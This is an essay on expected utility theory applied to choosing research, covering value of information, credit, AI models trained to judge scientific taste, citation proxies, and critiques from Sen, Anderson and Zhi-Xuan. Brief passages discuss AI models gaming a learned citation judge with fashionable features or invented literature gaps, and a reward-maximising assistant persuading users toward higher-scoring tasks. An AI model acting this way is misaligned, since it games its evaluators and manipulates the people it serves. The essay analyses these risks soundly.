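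| Test result | Probability | Chance of success after this result | Best choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.86 | risky project | 0.86 |
| Negative | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44 | 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27 | safe project | 0.70 |

The average over the two results is 0.788, so this test is worth 0.088. The scientist should run it if it uses resources worth 0.05, but not if they are worth 0.1. A test that is right less than about 61% of the time is worth nothing, because even a positive result would leave the risky project's chance of success below 70%, so the scientist would choose the safe project whatever the test showed.

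The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that makes the best choice after each result. The agent can always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway. In symbols,

Σ P(result) × max EU(act | result) ≥ max EU(act),

where EU is expected utility and each maximum is over the available acts. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, and that gathering the evidence does not itself affect the outcome.

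Good's result also depends on the independence axiom. Suppose an agent has the same three utilities but follows Buchak's theory with the risk function r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements. It values the safe project at 0.7. If it uses the 80% test and acts on the result, it has a 48% chance of a full explanation, a 44% chance of a partial one and an 8% chance of nothing. Buchak's rule values this at 0.7 × 0.92² + 0.3 × 0.48², or about 0.66, which is less than the safe project. But after a positive result the agent would take the risky project, because it would then value that project at about 0.73. So it refuses a free test to stop itself from acting on the result. This seems odd for a scientist, and it gives researchers a reason to accept independence that doesn't depend on the threat of being exploited.

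### Choosing experiments

Bayesian experimental design applies the same calculation to several possible experiments. For each one, the researcher works out how likely each result is, what the best next step would be after it, and how much utility to expect from that step. The researcher averages this utility over the results, subtracts the cost of the experiment and picks the experiment with the highest total.

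Often nobody knows yet how the knowledge will be used. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed ranking experiments by how much they reduce uncertainty on average, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The scientist's 60% estimate leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and the 80% test removes 0.27 of them on average. A test that is right 60% of the time removes about 0.03 bits, even though it has no value to someone who only has to choose between the two projects. Lindley's measure therefore suits a researcher who wants to know the answer for its own sake or expects to find a use for it later.

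In *Virtual laboratories*, Klami, Damoulas and colleagues (2024) describe a related method used in a materials laboratory. The researchers wanted to find the settings that extract the most lignin, a natural polymer, from birch wood. A program used a statistical model of how yield depends on temperature and reaction severity to choose the next experiment. Scientists ran the experiment and returned the data, and the program updated its model. It found how to maximise the yield with relatively few of these slow experiments.

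Researchers may ignore such a program's recommendations. Klami and colleagues point out that this can mean the researchers are biased, or that they have useful information that the program lacks. An observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which, as Armstrong and Mindermann found for behaviour in general. In the lignin experiment, at least the goal was clear, because the scientists had set the program to maximise yield.

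### The scientist's reward and the community's

Peirce's theory assumes that research aims to find the truth. Mapping Ignorance quotes him as adding that the economics are "entirely different" for someone seeking personal distinction, and that people doing that sort of research seem to understand this well enough.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that science can benefit when scientists care about their own credit. Suppose two scientists are working on the same problem. One method has a 60% chance of solving it and another has a 50% chance, and the chances are independent. If both scientists succeed, they split the credit. If they use the same method, they succeed or fail together.

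| | Both use the stronger method | One moves to the weaker method |
|---|---|---|
| Expected credit of the scientist who could move | 0.6 × ½ = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × ½ = 0.35 |
| Expected credit of the other scientist | 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 × ½ = 0.45 |
| Chance that someone solves the problem | 0.6 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 |

A scientist who wants only to use the method most likely to work would stay with the stronger one, and if both scientists did so, the community's chance of success would be 0.6 instead of 0.8. A scientist who wants credit would move to the other method, and so would one who wants the problem solved and doesn't care who solves it. These last two make the same choice but have different reward functions, so observing the move would not reveal which reward function a scientist has.

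Credit does not always lead to the best division of labour. If the weaker method has only a 40% chance of success, moving to it lowers the scientist's expected credit from 0.30 to 0.28 but raises the community's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.76. A prize equivalent to 0.03 units of credit for trying the neglected method would be enough to make the scientist switch. Funders and journals make choices of this kind whenever they decide what to reward, and they need some idea of the community's utility function.

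### Learning what scientists value

Several groups have tried to learn such a function from data. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations.

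They then trained language models to read the titles and abstracts of two papers and predict which had more citations. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper when shown the pair in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the training data, the trained model scored 83.1%.

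The researchers used this judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model produces a group of ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The reward is for the whole outcome, since each idea gets one score when it is complete.

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected total citations. Maximising this would mean valuing a 1% chance of 10,000 citations as much as a certain 100. Early writers on probability valued money in the same way, until Bernoulli objected. A community that cared about steady progress might prefer the certain 100. The citation pairs show only which papers did better, so they cannot settle which risks were worth taking.

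Citations also add up the choices of many people, who may disagree. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare 15 pairs of research proposals each. Their system gives every proposal one set of scores, shared across researchers, on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. It then learns how much weight each researcher gives to each criterion, starting from weights that predict the community's judgements.

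Suppose one proposal scores 5 for novelty and 2 for generality, and another scores 3 and 4. A researcher who gives novelty twice the weight of generality prefers the first, by 12 to 10, while one who does the reverse prefers the second, by 11 to 9. Fan and colleagues found researchers with opposite preferences like these on the same pairs. Changing the weights was not always enough to fit their preferences, so the system also needed conditional rules, such as valuing novelty only when the method is simple.

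Fifteen choices between two options carry at most 15 bits of information, so the system has to draw much of its description of a researcher from the community. This works for researchers with fairly typical tastes, but it will tend to make unusual researchers look more typical than they are.

A larger set of ratings shows how much individuals differ. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, written in response to 400 real requests. The team trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then tested how well each reward model predicted which of two ideas every rater would prefer. The table gives the accuracy for the two researchers.

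| Whose preferences | Model trained on their own ratings | Model trained on the other researcher's ratings | Models trained on the language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| Second researcher | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

The two researchers' reward models were almost interchangeable, but the language models' ratings predicted neither researcher's preferences well. Two of the language models agreed much more closely with each other, and their reward models predicted each other's preferences more than 90% of the time. A funder who used language models as a panel of judges could therefore mistake their agreement for a consensus among scientists. Part of the difference between the people and the language models may come from the method, because the people gave each idea one overall rating and the language models gave it seven separate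 scores.

Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small model to write ideas. The first researcher preferred the small model's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the second in 17 of 30. Both results favour the small models, but a fair coin would give 19 or more heads in 30 tosses about one time in ten.

Even experienced researchers may not have settled preferences for a model to learn. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their judgements. They kept only the judgements that researchers said they held strongly. Discussion and filtering together raised agreement with other researchers from 53%, barely better than chance, to 68%. For the final 92 pairs of proposals, they estimate that human researchers would agree with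 the chosen answer 77% of the time, while the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The discussions may have helped researchers notice what they already valued, or may have created some of the agreement.

### Skill at reaching a given aim

A researcher can be good at choosing experiments without knowing which problems matter. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) counts both abilities as parts of research taste but measures only the first. The test gives a model a fixed problem in AI research and limited computing time. The model designs experiments, a separate program runs them and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Because every model uses the same program, differences in coding ability have little effect on the score.

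Sherburn compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight problems, using the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' performance while using computing for experiments an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Such a model is good at what Good and Lindley's calculations describe, picking experiments whose results are likely to change what it does next. Its score doesn't depend on whether the problem was worth solving, since the test writers had already decided that. A model could therefore score very well on TasteVal and badly on TASTE. If research aims remain hard to specify while this skill keeps improving, mistakes in choosing the aim will do more harm, because capable systems will pursue the wrong aim more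 efficiently.

### Citations and solved problems as proxies

Citations are used as a proxy for the value of research, and in mathematics the number of solved problems is often used the same way. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object that AI companies use such problems to measure their models' capabilities, while mathematicians want something else from the problems.

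第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the argument in more detail. Solving problems is both a way to reach conceptual understanding and a proxy for it. When a person solves a famous problem, it usually means someone has found a new idea or method. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify it until students can learn it, which may take decades. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which such ideas develop. They also object that companies have announced solutions too hastily to extract what is new in them or to credit earlier work.

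A small example shows how a good proxy can fail. Suppose a solved problem gives an answer worth 1 and, when people solve it, ideas worth 9. As long as people do all the solving, the number of solved problems is an accurate proxy for value, but only because every answer comes with ideas worth 9. Now suppose a machine's solutions contain ideas worth only 1, so each solution is worth 2. Twenty of them are worth 40, which is less than the 50 from five human solutions, but a count of solved problems ranks the twenty higher.

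The same could happen with citations. Tong and colleagues trained their judge on papers that were not written to score well with it. Once a second model is trained to score well, it may produce features that used to accompany good work, such as a fashionable topic, without the good work. Gu and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewriting each idea in neutral language before scoring it, so that persuasive wording could not raise the reward. They also subtracted points for invented gaps in the literature and for studies that nobody could carry out. Each penalty only removes a way to cheat that someone has already noticed.

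This objection is compatible with describing mathematicians as maximising an unknown reward function. The signatories rank understanding above a list of answers and would reject a measure that reversed this ranking, so they are disputing the choice of function. For them, a good outcome depends on whether a theorem is true, but also on how people found the proof, whether others can use its ideas, and whether students learned from working on the problem. A score for whole histories can take all of this into account. In practice, however, nobody knows how to score understanding automatically, even though the signatories can recognise it.

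In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation, then proofs that rely on computers, and then the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb fully. A community could likewise work together to understand proofs by AI.

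Nguyen may be right that this kind of understanding would be valuable. In the example, eighty machine solutions would be worth 160, and studying them might reveal more ideas. But people have to do the studying, and according to the declaration, haste leaves them without the time. Nguyen's reply also makes the aim harder to specify. If the standard of understanding changes with the tools, a reward function learned from today's mathematicians may not match the judgement of their successors.

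### Aims that mislead the search

Even when a goal is right, choosing each step by how close it gets to the goal can work badly. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with simulated robots in a maze. A program randomly varied the robots' controllers over many generations. One version of the program kept the robots that finished closest to the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and kept robots that finished far from where earlier ones had.

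In 39 of 40 runs, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit of a difficult maze. Selecting for closeness to the exit succeeded in only 3 of 40. Robots that entered dead ends near the exit scored well on closeness, so the program kept refining them, but a robot first had to move away from the exit to reach it. Two-legged robots produced by novelty search also walked further, averaging about 4 metres, compared with 2.9 metres when the program selected for distance.

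Lehman and Stanley conclude that ambitious goals often mislead, because the steps towards such a goal don't resemble it. Early computers used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and telephones. A funder in 1900 who supported only work that looked like progress towards a computer would probably not have funded vacuum tubes.

Novelty search still has an objective. It maximises a score that depends on where all the earlier robots went, so the score isn't a Markov reward. Lehman and Stanley also judged both methods by how often a robot reached the exit, and by that standard rewarding novelty worked better than rewarding closeness to the exit.

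Straight-line distance was a poor proxy for progress. If the program had rewarded robots for shortening the remaining distance along the corridors, robots in dead ends would have scored badly because they still had a long way to go. But calculating that distance requires a map, and a program with a map would not need to search. Scientists usually have the same problem. They may know what a cure would look like without knowing which of today's results will lead to one.

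The value of information gives a reason to explore in such cases. A robot that reaches an unexplored corner teaches the program something about the maze even if the corner is far from the exit. An agent that planned the whole search would value this information, which a step-by-step reward for closeness leaves out. Such an agent might choose novelty search, as long as there were not too many places to go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the maze, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search rarely found the exit. The number of possible experiments in a real science is also practically unlimited, so researchers need some sense of which new things are worth trying.

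### Discoveries that nobody has thought of

Savage's theorem applies to an agent that knows what every act would lead to in every possible state of the world. Savage did not think people could know this even for a picnic or a game of chess. He thought of real decisions as taking place in small worlds, which leave out most of the detail. The scientist's choice between two projects is a small world with three outcomes.

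Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argues that expected utility theory restricts AI systems to narrow applications that are small worlds in this sense. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, which are not narrow. Each of these problems is still a small world for scoring answers, because a stated problem specifies what would count as a solution, but there is no such specification for deciding which new questions mathematicians should ask.

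The outcomes in a small world have uncertain consequences of their own. A full explanation might lead to a cure, to a weapon or to nothing more. Its utility of 1 has to summarise all these possibilities, and the scientist may be able to judge it without listing them. Discoveries that nobody would have listed as outcomes are harder to handle. In the 1890s the physicist Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen from the air was slightly denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds. The difference came from argon, an element that almost never reacts with anything. A chemist choosing projects in 1890 could hardly have compared finding argon with finding a better dye.

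One reply is that the chemist could have ranked the two discoveries if someone had described them. On Gustafsson's view, a preference is a disposition to rank things when comparing them, so the chemist may have had one without using it. This reply works for argon, which can be described in a sentence. It is less convincing for a discovery that takes years of study to understand, because those years may change what the student cares about. The student's eventual ranking would then reflect different preferences from the ones they started with.

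The scientist could also add an outcome called "something unforeseen" and estimate its value from the past. Suppose one in fifty programmes of careful measurement has led to a surprise, and the scientist values a typical surprise at 20 times a full explanation. This adds 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 to the expected utility of the next programme. If the scientist values a surprise at only 5 times as much, it adds 0.1. The difference could easily change which project the scientist chooses, and there is little evidence for either valuation. Savage admitted that a small world can satisfy all his postulates and still give probabilities that disagree with those of a more detailed one. He thought this unlikely to mislead people but had no practical test for it.

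The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that an agent who discovers a new possibility should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose the scientist thought a signal had a 60% chance of coming from a known kind of star and a 40% chance of being noise. A colleague then suggests a new kind of object, and the scientist gives this a probability of 10%. The other two probabilities become 54% and 36%, still in the ratio of three to two. The scientist can extend the utility scale in a similar way, by giving a new outcome a value above 1 or below 0 and leaving the old values unchanged. Neither step helps the scientist before the colleague speaks, and the suggestion may also be a reason to doubt the old ratio.

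Planning for surprises may therefore depend on rules of thumb. The value of further additions to knowledge usually declines, but Peirce cited Rayleigh's work on nitrogen as a case where a small addition suddenly became very useful. He recommended continuing research that already had trained people and working equipment, but spending new money mainly on opening new fields. He thought these would probably be more profitable, and would at any rate stay profitable for longer.

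## Whether the view is economically narrow

Peirce gave scientific knowledge a money value so that he could compare studies, and many critics suspect that utility theory treats everything this way. Their suspicion combines several complaints, and an answer to one may not answer the others: that the theory assumes people are selfish, measures everything on one scale, starts from preferences when it should start from reasons, and sets the wrong standard for anyone who acts in a social role.

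### Selfishness

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't restrict whose interests an outcome serves. Suppose a scientist is looking for a cure, and a rival has better equipment. The scientist gives a utility of 1 to the rival finding the cure this year, 0.8 to finding it alone in five years, and 0 to nobody finding it. Sharing data would give the rival a 70% chance of success, while keeping it would give the scientist a 50% chance. Sharing then has an expected utility of 0.7 and keeping the data has 0.4, so the scientist maximises expected utility by sharing, even though the rival would get the credit for a cure. The axioms also allow preferences based on curiosity. Someone who would pay to learn whether one of Jupiter's moons has life, and would never tell anybody, prefers knowing to having the money.

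The theory's reputation for narrowness comes largely from economists. Francis Edgeworth's 1881 book *Mathematical Psychics* made it the first principle of economics that "every agent is actuated only by self interest". *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) cites this line as Sen's example of the narrow theory. Simple models still often leave other people out. Naudé points out that the basic calculation of the best choice counts only effects on the person choosing, and that including harm to others requires an extra term.

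Gary Becker, who applied economic methods to crime, discrimination and family life, rejected Edgeworth's principle. In the Nobel lecture *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) describes the approach as a method of analysis that works for people who are "selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic". Becker needed this range of motives to explain discrimination, because employers who care only about productivity would not turn down good workers. Becker therefore added a "discrimination coefficient" to the wage. For example, an employer with a coefficient of 0.2 treats a black worker's wage of $20 an hour as if it were $24, and so pays $2 an hour more to hire an equally productive white worker for $22.

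Some of Becker's other examples sound more like the caricature. Becker was late for a student's oral examination, so he weighed the chance and size of a parking fine against the price of a car park, and parked illegally. He then thought that the city had probably made a similar calculation when setting its fines, and his first question to the student was to work out the best behaviour for both sides. When Becker analysed schooling as an investment in "human capital", critics complained that this treated people as machines. In the Acton Institute interview *Economic Imperialism*, he accepted the label "economic imperialist" but denied being a crude materialist.

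Becker assumes more than the axioms require. He assumes that people look ahead, stay consistent over time and maximise their welfare as they conceive it. Sen objects in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005) that Becker broadened the content of self-interest but still saw rationality as the pursuit of it. The theorem doesn't assume that people maximise their own welfare. The scientist who shares data may think that sharing is worse for them, however broadly they conceive their welfare, and still prefer to share.

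In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Becker and George Stigler restricted preferences further, proposing that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone. A critical Mises Daily article with the same title describes this as startling, since people who switch from chocolate to vanilla ice cream ordinarily say that their tastes have changed. Stigler and Becker proposed the restriction because an economist who can attribute any puzzling behaviour to a change of taste has not explained it. Suppose someone listens to more music every year. On their account, listening builds skill, so that an hour that once gave one unit of enjoyment now gives two. Each unit of enjoyment then takes half as much listening, and the person chooses more music with the same tastes as before.

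The theorem, by contrast, lets tastes vary without limit, which is why it fits so much behaviour. Stigler and Becker gave up some of that generality to make predictions that could prove wrong. Their assumption of shared tastes looks doubtful for scientists, since Fan and colleagues found researchers in the same field with opposite preferences about the same proposals. Stigler and Becker could reply that the researchers differ in training rather than taste, but they would then have to show which differences in training produce which preferences.

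### One scale for everything

Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) argues that people value things in different ways, not just in different amounts. A scientist may love a child, respect a colleague, admire a proof and use a pipette. Each attitude has its own standards. The scientist can throw the pipette away when a better one arrives, but treating a colleague this way would be a failure of respect. For Anderson, an action is rational if it adequately expresses the attitudes a person has reason to hold. On this view, someone who would sell a friendship, even for a very high price, has misunderstood friendship. A number that records only how much someone values a friend leaves out the way in which they value them.

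Decision analysts have a partial reply. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa showed how to combine several goals into one utility function without first turning them into money. Suppose the head of a laboratory cares about scientific insight, x, and the training of students, y, each on a utility scale from 0 to 1. If the head's preferences between gambles on either goal never depend on the level of the other, the combined function has the form

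u(x, y) = ax + by + (1 − a − b)xy.

To find a, we ask the head to compare full insight with no training to a gamble that gives either both in full or neither. If the head is indifferent when the chance of both is 60%, then a is 0.6. Suppose the same question about full training with no insight gives b = 0.3.

| Project | Insight | Training | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse an existing survey | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.018 = 0.618 |
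| Build a new instrument | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.048 = 0.648 |

The head should build the instrument. Measuring insight and training on one scale doesn't imply a fixed rate of exchange between them, because full training adds 0.3 to the utility of a project with no insight and 0.4 to that of one with full insight. Keeney used this method in a study of Mexico City's airport, where the goals included lower costs, less noise, fewer displaced residents and fewer accident casualties.

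Anderson could accept this arithmetic and still deny that people can answer such questions about everything they value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, draw on Anderson's work and give the example of someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two. Their preferences would then be incomplete, and no single utility function would represent them. In narrower decisions, such as buying groceries, people usually know how to weigh quality against cost.

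Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose describing decisions in three stages. A person judges the options by each value separately, then trades the values off where possible, and acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. This keeps information that a single score discards. For example, the scores of 0.648 and 0.618 don't show that training decided the matter. To predict the head's view of a project that trains technicians instead of students, one would need to know why training counted.

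### Choosing between theories

Scientists also weigh competing virtues when they choose between theories. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed five virtues of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Copernicus's astronomy, with the sun at the centre, shows how these can conflict. It was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, and it clashed with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones by putting the earth at the centre. It gave a simpler account of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, but calculating their positions took about as much work. Two scientists who accepted all five virtues could therefore weigh them differently and choose different theories. Kuhn concluded that the virtues guide a choice without dictating it. Utility theory can represent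 the two scientists with different utility functions.

Samir Okasha's *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011) raised the more serious possibility that there is no acceptable way to combine the virtues. Okasha treats each virtue as a voter that ranks the theories.

| Virtue | Best theory | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

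Two of the three virtues favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so majority voting produces a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. With at least three theories, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a complete and transitive overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If every virtue favours one theory over another, so does the overall ranking.
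- The overall order of two theories depends only on how each virtue orders those two.
- No single virtue always decides.

Okasha's way out, which follows Sen's work on voting, is to use more information than rankings. Suppose we can score the theories.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Simplicity | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Scope | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Total with simplicity counted twice | 19 | 22 | 21 |

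The cycle disappears, but the best theory depends on the weights, as Kuhn had said.

Jacob Stegenga replied in 2015 that scientists don't have this kind of information. It is hard to say how much simpler one theory is than another, and harder to compare that difference with a difference in accuracy. In the same year, Michael Morreau questioned whether Arrow's theorem applies. The theorem requires a rule that can handle every possible set of rankings, but a theory that is simpler than another could not have been less simple. The rule therefore only has to handle the rankings that theories can really have, and an acceptable rule may exist for those.

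Arrow's theorem is less of a threat to an individual scientist's utility function than it first appears, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from the scientist's overall preferences and doesn't require anyone to derive them from separate rankings for each virtue. The laboratory head supplied the weights by answering questions about trade-offs, and a scientist with settled preferences about theories could do the same. But these weights express what the scientist wants from a theory, and it isn't obvious that this should affect what the scientist reports as true.

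### Values in scientific findings

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't keep science apart from value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug is free of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If wrongly accepting a claim is L times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a scientist who maximises expected utility should accept it when its probability is above L/(L + 1). If L is 4 for the buckles and 99 for the drug, the thresholds are 80% and 99%, so a probability of 95% is enough for the buckles but not for the drug.

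Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can't know all the uses of a claim. For example, a broken buckle is embarrassing in a classroom but may be fatal on a mountain. So he thought scientists should give probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had already answered that giving a probability of 95% also means accepting a claim about the probability on imperfect evidence.

Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, reads this exchange as an argument within decision theory and treats the values in science as utilities. In Winsberg's example, a pedestrian asks an expert whether it is safe to cross in front of a truck. An expert who values the pedestrian's life 1,000 times as much as getting across should say yes if the chance of a collision is below about one in 1,000. That answer doesn't help a pedestrian who values their life a million times as much as crossing,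 and the pedestrian can't infer the probability from "yes". Winsberg adds that the expert may not know how much of the answer came from a belief about the truck and how much from a fear of accidents.

Real research involves many such decisions. Winsberg describes a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa, which predicted that one policy would prevent 20,585 deaths over twenty years. The modellers divided drinkers into five wealth groups. Ten groups would also have shown any shift of wealth between the poorest tenth and the tenth above it. Someone who cared most about the very poor might want that detail, while someone who cared most about saving lives might think it would distract from a good policy. Winsberg concludes that scientists can't give the public a usable list of the values behind their findings, and that the public can't give scientists a list to work from. A modeller needs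 to know what people would sacrifice for the environment, not just that they value it.

Savage's theorem shows that this is a practical problem, because the theorem derives separate probabilities and utilities from a complete set of preferences. To learn those preferences, an interviewer would have to ask the modellers about a huge number of hypothetical choices, including bets on drinkers' behaviour that have no effect on policy.

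Winsberg also holds that a scientist's values are never really in conflict, because the right decision problem would always reveal a definite trade-off. The philosopher Matt Brown, whom Winsberg quotes, thinks people have many values and no agreed way to rank them in advance, so they have to use judgment when the values clash. Winsberg defines values by what people would choose if forced, but a modeller who chose five groups may have picked that number without ranking it above ten. Winsberg's case against lists of values doesn't depend on the claim that values never conflict, and would be stronger without it, since nobody can report a trade-off they haven't yet made.

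### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment, two departures from narrow self-interest. Your concern about other people's torture is sympathy if the thought of it makes you ill. It is commitment if the thought doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sen considers acting on sympathy egoistic in one important sense, because your own feelings are at stake. Peacock argues that the two differ in the reason for a choice, not in how well off the person expects to be. Someone may feel better after helping to stop torture and still have acted from commitment.

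Choices can sometimes reveal this difference in reasons. Suppose someone could pay to stop the torture, or pay less for a pill that would end their distress about it. Someone who wanted only to end their distress would buy the pill, while someone committed to ending the torture would pay to stop it. The first person's utility function depends on their feelings, and the second's depends on whether the torture continues. A utility function can therefore represent a commitment to an outcome, as long as whoever writes it doesn't assume that only the agent's welfare counts.

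Sen's best-known objection is to how economists use the function once they have it. As quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complains that they expect one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices.

| | Report it | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's welfare | 3 | 8 |
| A utility function that fits the researcher's choice | 1 | 0 |

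The researcher reports it. An economist who assumed that people choose what is best for them would conclude that reporting made the researcher better off, even though it may have ended their career. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because its utility function represents preferences between outcomes, whatever the reasons behind them.

Sen proposed also ranking a person's preference rankings. A researcher might think it better to act on the moral ranking than on the welfare ranking, but still stay silent. A function fitted to that choice would score silence higher and would not show that the researcher was ashamed.

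Sen later argued that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even if those goals include the good of others. This can sound like nonsense, since any goal I pursue seems to be mine. In the *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), the philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid accepts this objection for individual goals, but argues that people also have shared goals, which are more than collections of individual ones.

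The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden have both studied a game that shows why this might matter. Suppose two scientists must each choose a data format without talking to each other. The project gains 10 if both choose the new format, 1 if both choose the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. Both care only about the project. A scientist who maximises expected utility should choose the new format only if the chance that the other will do so is above one in eleven, even though it seems the obvious choice. If each is sure that the other will choose the old format, both will choose it, and neither can improve the result by switching alone. Making them less selfish would not help, since they already care only about the project. Two people who ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" will both choose the new format.

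An observer could still describe their choice as maximising expected utility, by supposing that each was confident enough about the other. This description captures the result of their reasoning but not the reasoning, and the same is true when we represent a duty as a penalty for breaking it. The omission matters when circumstances change. Suppose a scientist always shares data after publication because that is the rule in their field. An observer might fit a function that gives sharing after publication a high score. If the field then requires sharing before publication, this function will wrongly predict that the scientist still waits until afterwards. A function that scored following the field's rule would predict correctly, but we could add that feature only after understanding the commitment in some other way.

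### Preferences and social roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related argument about artificial intelligence. They object to four ideas that researchers often combine:

- People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
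- A system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- A system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Against the first two ideas, they mostly use other critics' doubts about completeness and empty descriptions. They also argue that expected utility theory gives no guidance on which basic preferences are acceptable. This lack of guidance matters most for the last two ideas, which turn preferences into instructions.

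Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose standards suited to the system's role in place of one person's preferences. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants. It informs people about hard choices without deciding for them, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. Suppose a scientist reviewing a rival's paper wants help writing an unfair review to delay it. A system that tried to satisfy the scientist's preferences as fully as possible would help, while one that followed the standards of peer review would offer to help with a fair review instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much existing training already works like this, because developers ask people to judge whether answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than whether they personally want them.

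Letting the reward depend on each instruction doesn't solve the problem. If a system gets 10 points for a literature search and 6 for a proof, and it adds up points across tasks, it has an incentive to persuade its user to ask for searches instead of proofs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system should leave two courses of events unranked if they contain different instructions, much as Thornley proposes for courses of different lengths. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

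For systems that serve many people, the usual argument relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose everyone satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as does the system, and they all agree about the probabilities. If the system also prefers whatever everyone prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them means comparing people whose utility scales have different units. Even with agreed weights, the sum may seem unfair. Suppose nine readers would each gain 1 from a system that copies a writer's stories, and the writer would lose 5. With equal weights the total is +4, so under this rule the system should copy the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto instead. More generally, they want the people affected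 by each kind of system to negotiate its rules.

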